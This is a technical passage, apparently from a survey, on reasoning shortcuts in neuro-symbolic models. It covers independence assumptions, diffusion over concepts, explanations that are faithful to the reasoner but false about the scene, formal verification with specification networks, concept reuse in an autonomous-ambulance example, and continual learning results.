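It would be cheaper to train one network that divides its probability between the possible readings. Most concept extractors can't do this because they predict each concept independently. The problem is the same as with the digits 0 and 2 earlier. In XOR with label 1, an even split between (0, 1) and (1, 0) makes each digit a 1 with probability one half, so an independent network also puts half of its probability on (0, 0) and (1, 1), which have the wrong label. More generally, if the two digits are 1 with probabilities $p$ and $q$, the probability of the correct label is

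$$p(1-q) + (1-p)q$$

which equals 1 only if one digit is certainly a 1 and the other certainly a 0. Training on the labels therefore forces the network to commit to one reading. van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues (2024), in *On the Independence Assumption in Neurosymbolic Learning*, had already proved that the usual losses bias independent networks towards overconfidence.

The 2025 paper by van Krieken and colleagues shows how general the problem is. Take a set $\mathcal{A}$ of maps that fit the labels. For a true combination $g$, the *confusion set* contains all its readings under those maps:

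$$V(g) = \{\alpha(g) : \alpha \in \mathcal{A}\}$$

By their theorem, an independent network can mix all the maps in $\mathcal{A}$ only if every confusion set keeps some concepts fixed and contains every combination of values for the others. For XOR, the set {(0, 1), (1, 0)} doesn't meet this condition, because neither digit is fixed and the set lacks (0, 0) and (1, 1).

The stopping rule illustrates both what the theorem rules out and what it allows. With an unrestricted extractor, a pedestrian alone has three possible readings: a red light, a pedestrian, or both. A set of the required form has one, two or four members here, so an independent network can't represent all three. But it can represent uncertainty about whether there is a pedestrian in addition to a red light, since "stop" follows either way, and about the green light, which the rule ignores. Expressing every possible weighting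 of the maps is harder still, because each true combination must then have at most two readings, and those two may differ in only one concept.

Faronius and Dos Martires argued in 2025 that independence isn't a practical problem, using a task in which the label is 0 only if both digits are 1. Van Krieken and colleagues reply that this task has no shortcut for a shared classifier, because the label 0 identifies the 1s and the remaining pairs then identify the 0s. They also concede that DeepProbLog's language can represent dependent concepts if the programmer adds extra variables, but benchmark programs usually don't include them.

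More expressive networks bring their own difficulties. Van Krieken and colleagues tested two kinds. A joint network gives a separate probability to each pair of digits, while an autoregressive network predicts one digit and then the other given the first. They trained these either with the Semantic Loss or with a uniform target, which rewards equal probabilities for all pairs that fit the label:

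| Network and training | Concept accuracy, no shortcut | Concept ECE, no shortcut | Label accuracy, XOR | Concept ECE, XOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent, Semantic Loss | 99.9% | 0.2% | 99.8% | 55.0% |
| Joint, uniform target | 75.7% | 0.8% | 99.7% | 6.6% |
| Autoregressive, Semantic Loss | 99.9% | 0.1% | 99.9% | 55.0% |
| Autoregressive, uniform target | 88.8% | 15.0% | 99.9% | 10.2% |

The autoregressive network can represent the right uncertainty on XOR, but with the Semantic Loss it still converged on one interpretation. The uniform target prevents this but lowers accuracy on the task without a shortcut. In that task, three pairs fit the label 1, and the target favors equal probabilities for all three, even though the other training examples determine which one is correct.

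*A homotopy-type-theoretic generalization of neurosymbolic inference* (2026) describes the goal as a uniform distribution over the confusion set, which avoids this problem because the set contains only readings that fit all the data. This is sensible if nothing favours one reading over another, but equal probabilities would discard useful evidence when the images make one reading more natural.

### Diffusion over concepts

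van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues (2025), in *Neurosymbolic Diffusion Models*, keep independent predictions but make them in several steps. Their system, NeSyDM, starts with every concept hidden. The network predicts all the concepts independently, and the system reveals some of them. It then predicts the rest again, this time taking the revealed values into account, and repeats this until nothing is hidden.

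For XOR with label 1, the first step might reveal a 0 or a 1 for the left digit, each with probability one half. The next step can then give the right digit the opposite value with certainty. Over many runs, half the results are (0, 1) and half are (1, 0), and all give the correct label. To choose a label, the system draws many such samples, applies the rules to each and takes the most frequent result.

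Because the true concepts are unknown, the system samples concepts from its own predictions, restricted as far as possible to those that fit the label, then hides some of them and trains the network to restore them. The loss also includes a term for predicting the label from partly hidden concepts and a term that rewards variety among the concepts that fit the label.

The table compares NeSyDM with DeepProbLog, alone and with bears. All values are percentages:

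| Task | Measure | DeepProbLog | With bears | NeSyDM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-Half | Label accuracy | 98.2 | 99.2 | 99.1 |
| | Concept accuracy | 42.8 | 43.3 | 71.2 |
| | Concept ECE | 69.4 | 36.8 | 4.6 |
| MNIST-EvenOdd | Label accuracy | 70.8 | 92.0 | 98.3 |
| | Concept accuracy | 0.4 | 0.5 | 20.3 |
| | Concept ECE | 81.0 | 28.8 | 2.6 |
| BDD-OIA | Action F1 | 63.7 | 60.8 | 61.7 |
| | Concept F1 | 10.4 | 19.3 | 18.5 |
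| | Concept ECE | 38.9 | 16.0 | 18.9 |

On the digit tasks, NeSyDM is much better calibrated. With 20% accuracy and an ECE of 2.6% on MNIST-EvenOdd, its average confidence must also be around 20%, so a user would know not to rely on its digits. Its concept accuracy is also higher, but on MNIST-EvenOdd it is little better than the 17% expected from picking at random among the maps that fit. On MNIST-Half, random picking would give about 62%. NeSyDM also got 28% of the unseen sums right on MNIST-Half but almost none on MNIST-EvenOdd.

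On the BDD-OIA street scenes, BEARS has a lower calibration error than NeSyDM, and the two methods find the concepts about equally well. The BDD-OIA values differ greatly from those in the BEARS paper, so only comparisons within the table are safe. The digit results come from a version of NeSyDM that needs the rules in compiled form to calculate the reward for variety, while the BDD-OIA results come from a simpler version.

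NeSyDM's main advantage over bears may be scale. On a route-planning task with 900 map squares, each with one of five possible costs, it found the shortest path 97.4% of the time. Van Krieken and colleagues note that NeSyDM still needs either rules that compile compactly or an output that splits into separate parts, and that its results depend heavily on how they weight the loss terms.

*Soft Ontology Priors over Latent Concept Posteriors for Weakly Supervised Neuro-Symbolic Learning* (2026) keeps the independent network and adds background knowledge about how the concepts relate, as a soft preference in the training objective. This may help the network learn better concepts, but the theorem about independent networks still applies to its predictions. Where the background knowledge doesn't determine which interpretation of the concepts is right, the network may still predict a wrong one with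 full confidence.

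## What explanations, formal verification and reuse depend on

Marconato and colleagues point out in their 2026 overview that a reasoning shortcut, where a network learns the wrong concepts, doesn't make decisions less accurate or cause them to break the rules, so it is no problem for someone who only wants accurate decisions that obey the rules. The wrong concepts matter when people use them for something else, such as explaining a decision, proving that a car is safe, or applying a new rule.

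The design guarantees two things, both only about the reasoner. A person can read its steps, and in designs that keep the rules at test time, the label follows from the predicted concepts. Both would still be true if the extractor ignored the image and picked its concepts at random. To conclude anything about the street, a user therefore also has to assume that the concepts describe the image, and the two guarantees don't establish that.

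### An explanation can be faithful and false

Suppose a person is crossing and there is no red light. A system whose "red light" detector also responds to pedestrians gives "red light" a probability of 0.97 and "pedestrian" 0.02. The probability of "stop" is then 0.97, and the explanation is "the car stopped because there was a red light."

This explanation is *faithful* to the reasoning step, because the decision did depend on that variable. If an engineer sets "red light" to zero and changes nothing else, the probability of "stop" falls to 0.02 and the car goes. But the explanation is false as a statement about the street. A reader would expect the car to move when the signal changes, but it will actually wait until the person has left the road.

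Not every neuro-symbolic design guarantees faithful explanations either. With the Semantic Loss, the concept head may correctly detect the pedestrian while the separate label head outputs "stop" because of, say, the brake lights of the car in front. The explanation "the car stopped because of a pedestrian" is then wrong about how the network reached its output, even though there is a pedestrian in the street.

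Someone who can see the scene can easily spot a false explanation, but many readers can't see it. An investigator reading the log after a rear-end collision might see "red light", learn that the signal was green, and send the signal detector for repair without learning that someone was crossing. Explanations from a faulty detector are also often true. In the earlier example of 100 frames, the detector comes on in 70, and 50 of those contain a red light, so a person who checks two random explanations has a 51% chance of finding both true.

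According to the overview, users can trace a decision back to the concepts with standard attribution methods, some based on gradients and some on formal logic. This adds little for the stopping rule, where the responsible concept is already obvious. It would be more useful to apply such a method one stage earlier, to find which pixels activated "red light". If those pixels belong to a person's coat, the concept is responding to the wrong thing.

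### Proving things about pedestrians

*Formal verification* means proving that a system has some property on every possible input, instead of testing it on a sample. The properties verified for neural networks can usually be written as formulas over inputs and outputs, such as "changing each pixel by less than 1% never changes the answer". "The car brakes for stop signs" can't be written this way, because nobody has a formula for which arrays of pixels contain a stop sign. Xie, Kersting and Neider (2022) remark in *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks* that anyone who had such a formula could use it as the detector and wouldn't need machine learning.

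Their solution is to let a second network stand in for the missing formula. If $f$ is the network that drives and $g$ is a *specification network* that recognises stop signs, the property becomes

$$g(x) = \text{yes} \;\Rightarrow\; f(x) = \text{decelerate} \quad \text{for every image } x$$

A program translates both networks into constraints, with one variable for the output of each neuron. A common type of neuron outputs the weighted sum of its inputs if that sum is positive and zero otherwise, so its constraints are linear equations plus a choice between two cases. A solver then looks for an image on which $g$ outputs "yes" and $f$ doesn't brake. Such an image is a counterexample, and the property is proven if the solver establishes that none exists.

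A toy version with pedestrians shows what can go wrong. Suppose each frame comes down to two numbers between 0 and 1, where $a$ measures how red the signal is and $b$ how much of the crossing a person occupies. The engineer takes the "pedestrian" detector from a neuro-symbolic predictor that has swapped pedestrians with red lights, so it depends on $a$:

$$g: \text{ pedestrian if } \max(0,\, a - 0.5) > 0 \qquad\quad f: \text{ stop if } \max(0,\, a - 0.4) > 0$$

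The driving network $f$ is dangerous because it ignores people. A counterexample to "the car stops whenever there is a pedestrian" would be a frame where $g$ comes on and $f$ doesn't stop, which requires $a > 0.5$ and $a \le 0.4$. No number satisfies both, so the solver certifies the property for all frames. Yet on a frame with $a = 0$ and $b = 0.9$, where a person fills the crossing and no signal is red, the car drives on. With a detector that used $b$ instead, this frame would have been a counterexample.

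The proof is valid, but it establishes only that the car stops whenever the detector $g$ comes on. To conclude that the car stops for pedestrians, we also need the premise that $g$ comes on whenever there is a pedestrian. No solver can check that premise, because it would need a formula for pedestrians, and $g$ was used because there isn't one. If the detector never comes on, the solver will certify any car.

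Only missed pedestrians undermine this proof. If the detector came on for every pedestrian and also for some lampposts, a car that stops whenever it comes on would still stop for every pedestrian. The false alarms would, however, produce spurious counterexamples, in which the detector comes on for a lamppost and the car rightly ignores it. For a property such as "the car never brakes without a reason", false alarms rather than missed pedestrians would undermine the proof.

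It is also tempting to verify a neuro-symbolic predictor against its own concepts, but this proves nothing about the network. If $p$ is the probability of a pedestrian and $r$ that of a red light, then DeepProbLog's probability for "stop" is

$$p + r - pr \;\ge\; p$$

so whenever the system's own detector puts a pedestrian above one half, "stop" is above one half too. This holds for an untrained network just as well.

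Xie and colleagues avoid the worst of these problems by training each specification network directly to recognise its class. They also recommend using different training data, and preferably a different architecture, from the network under test, so that the two don't share systematic errors. This is a sensible precaution against ordinary errors, but it wouldn't be enough for a detector trained through the stopping rule, because the rule allows the swap whatever the data or architecture. Xie and colleagues suggest that regulators or certification bodies might one day publish reference networks, in which case one wrong network would invalidate every proof that relied on it.

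Xie and colleagues experimented with small networks, most with three hidden layers of 5 to 35 neurons, on handwritten digits and German traffic signs. One property they checked was that whenever the specification network recognises a class, the main network outputs that class. On the digits, the solver found a counterexample in every case except one, where it ran out of time. On the traffic signs, shrunk to 16 by 16 pixels, it proved the property for every network. They believe that the low resolution explains this. It would be surprising, though, for two separately trained networks to agree on every possible image, and the solver would also prove the property if the specification networks never recognised any class. Before relying on such a result, one should at least use the solver to find an image that the specification network recognises.

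### What a proof adds to a test

The missing premise can be tested on annotated frames, though not proven. If the solver has shown that the car always stops when $g$ comes on, the car can only fail to stop for a pedestrian that $g$ misses:

$$P(\text{go} \mid \text{pedestrian}) \;\le\; P(g = \text{no} \mid \text{pedestrian})$$

If the detector finds the pedestrian in all of 100 independently drawn frames that contain one, the 3% limit from the earlier calculation applies to its miss rate, and so to the rate at which the car fails to stop, for frames of that kind. But an engineer could get the same limit without any proof by running the car on those 100 frames and seeing it stop correctly every time. The proof also covers every other frame in which the detector reports a pedestrian, including frames from kinds of street that the sample lacks.

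Probabilities can also enter the verification itself. Morettin, Passerini and Sebastiani (2024), in *Probabilistic ML Verification via Weighted Model Integration*, ask whether a requirement holds with at least a probability $k$, given a model of the inputs that the system will meet:

$$P(\text{requirement} \mid \text{precondition, system}) \ge k$$

Computing how often a network behaves as it should can reveal faults that accuracy hides. One small network was trained to predict from working hours, experience and hourly wage whether someone earns more than $35,000 a year, and it was right 90% of the time. Raising any one of these inputs should raise the prediction, but for one of the three this failed in 20% of the input space.

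Morettin and colleagues' framework would allow "a stop sign is nearby" as a precondition, with what they call a certified network deciding when it holds, but they leave this to future work. Certifying the network would require establishing that it recognises stop signs, which is the difficulty discussed here. The input model also needs checking, because a probability computed for the wrong mix of streets is wrong. They say that scaling beyond very simple models remains an open challenge, so dashcam images are probably out of reach for now. The overview cites more recent work on neuro-symbolic verification by Manginas and colleagues (2025) and warns that, across the whole approach, wrong concepts change the meaning of the property that the solver verifies.

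### The ambulance

In their 2023 paper, Marconato and colleagues illustrate the danger of reuse with an autonomous ambulance. A car has learned to stop for red lights and pedestrians, and its extractor classifies pedestrians as red lights. Engineers move the extractor to an ambulance and add the rule that in an emergency the vehicle may ignore red lights but must still stop for pedestrians. This is what happens when someone crosses in front of it and no light is red:

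| | In the street | According to the extractor |
|---|---|---|
| Red light | no | yes |
| Pedestrian | yes | no |
| Decision under the ordinary rule | stop | stop |
| Decision under the emergency rule | stop | go |

The new rule is correct, and the reasoner applies it correctly. The explanation, "there is an emergency and nobody is on the road", also looks reassuring.

In the earlier ambulance example, only four of the 27 concept maps that fit the ordinary rule also fit the emergency rule. Another eight make the ambulance wait needlessly at red lights but cause no other error. The remaining 15 send it forward in at least one kind of scene with a pedestrian, because they map "pedestrian alone" or "pedestrian and red light" to "red light alone".

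An ordinary network that maps images to "stop" or "go" couldn't make this mistake, but only because nobody could give it the emergency rule without retraining it. Reuse is attractive because it lets people change a rule without new training data. But this also makes the error hard to catch, since new training data would have included pedestrians in front of ambulances.

### Learning one task after another

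The ambulance example is hypothetical, but researchers have taken measurements in *continual learning*, where a network learns a sequence of tasks and must keep its earlier skills. Networks tend to lose old skills when they train on new data, so most methods store a few old examples and train on them again. In *Neuro-Symbolic Continual Learning*, Marconato, Bontempo and colleagues (2023) combined such methods with DeepProbLog on digits and on pictures of rendered objects.

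When the tasks allowed no shortcuts, the rules helped a great deal. One test used a sequence of nine addition tasks, each with only two of the possible sums. DeepProbLog, whose addition rules are fixed and so can't be forgotten, ended with 62% of labels correct across all tasks, using a replay method called DER++ and no concept annotations. A concept bottleneck model, which has to learn addition as well, reached 18% with the same replay method and 10% of its examples annotated.

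Two other sequences did allow shortcuts. One had four sums of even digits (0 + 6, 4 + 6, 2 + 8 and 4 + 8), followed by all sums of odd digits. In the other, the system had to say whether two objects had the same colour, the same shape, both or neither, and each of five tasks introduced two new colours and two new shapes. After the last task, the researchers also tested combinations that had never occurred in training. The table compares DER++ with their own method, COOL, and all values are percentages:

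| Sequence | Method | Examples with concept annotations | Labels | Concepts | Labels on new combinations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | DER++ | none | 36.3 | 23.6 | 3.7 |
| | COOL | none | 38.8 | 24.1 | 4.9 |
| | DER++ | 1 | 76.8 | 49.0 | 5.9 |
| | COOL | 1 | 67.9 | 77.7 | 53.2 |
| Objects | DER++ | none | 85.5 | 11.1 | 23.2 |
| | COOL | none | 70.7 | 8.5 | 25.6 |
| | DER++ | 1 | 83.0 | 20.9 | 32.4 |
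| | COOL | 1 | 83.2 | 85.9 | 91.1 |

The low scores on new combinations are about what we would expect from the shortcuts. Marconato and colleagues report that replay methods often read 4 as 9, perhaps because the two look alike, and the four sums then require reading 0 as 5, 2 as 7, 6 as 1 and 8 as 3. A network that makes these errors but reads the odd digits correctly gets half its concepts right. Among the new pairs, it gets only 0 + 8 and 2 + 6 right, or about 6% if all new pairs are equally common. DER++ with annotations scored 49.0% on concepts and 5.9% on new pairs.

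For the objects, the correct answer for every new combination is "neither", so a score of 23% means that the system reported a false match more than three times out of four. No single task requires more than two names for colours and two for shapes. If the network uses the same two names in every task, two objects from different tasks will differ in colour name half of the time and in shape name half of the time, so the system will answer "neither" in a quarter of the cases. A user who looked only at the 85.5% for labels would not have known about these errors.

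COOL adds a penalty computed on the stored examples $M$:

$$\frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{(x,\tilde q,y)\in M}\Big[\alpha\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p_\theta(C \mid x)\,\|\,\tilde q\big) - \beta \log p_\theta(y \mid x)\Big]$$

where $\tilde q$ is the concept prediction that the network made for $x$ before the current task, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are weights. The first part keeps old concepts stable and the second keeps old labels correct. The researchers prove that a network which fits the new task and stays close to the old concepts also does well on the old tasks, provided the old network did. But stability only helps if the concepts were right to begin with, and without annotations COOL faithfully preserved wrong ones. Annotating 1% of the examples, about 12 per task for the objects, raised its accuracy on new combinations from 26% to 91%.

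On the digits, the system that learned better concepts was less accurate on the familiar tasks, at 67.9% against 76.8%, so someone choosing between the two systems by label accuracy would have picked the one that fails on new pairs. The experiments involved only digits and simple rendered objects, so they don't show how much annotation a sequence of driving tasks would need.

### What names offer an auditor

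Even so, there is a good argument for the design. A variable named "pedestrian" is supposed to be on exactly when a pedestrian is present, and an auditor can test this with photographs. A value inside an ordinary network has no stated meaning to test. The auditor can still test whether a car driven by such a network stops for pedestrians, but if it doesn't, the test doesn't show where the fault is. If a neuro-symbolic predictor applies its rules at test time, the auditor can check the concepts behind a wrong decision, because wrong concepts point to the extractor and correct ones point to the rules.

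Some faults are also easy to repair once someone has found them. If two concepts have each other's names, switching the names corrects every rule that uses them, including the ambulance rule. If the network has merged concepts, it needs retraining, but the engineer at least knows which annotations to collect.

Testing costs much less than annotating the training data. Checking each of the 21 concepts in the full driving dataset on 200 frames takes 4,200 yes-or-no judgements instead of about 338,000. (Finding the frames adds to this. For a concept that occurs in fewer than 1% of them, someone has to look through at least 10,000 or so to find 100 examples.)

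One could reply that a wrong name is worse than no name, and the ambulance example supports this. Nobody would have written a rule about pedestrians using a variable called "c2" without first finding out what c2 responds to. The name made that check seem unnecessary. The investigator with the log would also have been better off with no explanation than with "red light".

The reply is right about people who can't or don't check, probably including most passengers and many engineers in a hurry. It doesn't apply to auditors, who look for wrong names. So the objection is mainly to displaying concept names before anyone has tested them. An engineer can easily avoid that, since renaming a variable doesn't affect the reasoner. Until the detector passes a test, the rules could use "c2, intended to mean pedestrian", though explanations would be less readable and a passenger would learn only that the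 car stopped because of c2. The record of the test could state which streets and lighting conditions it covered.
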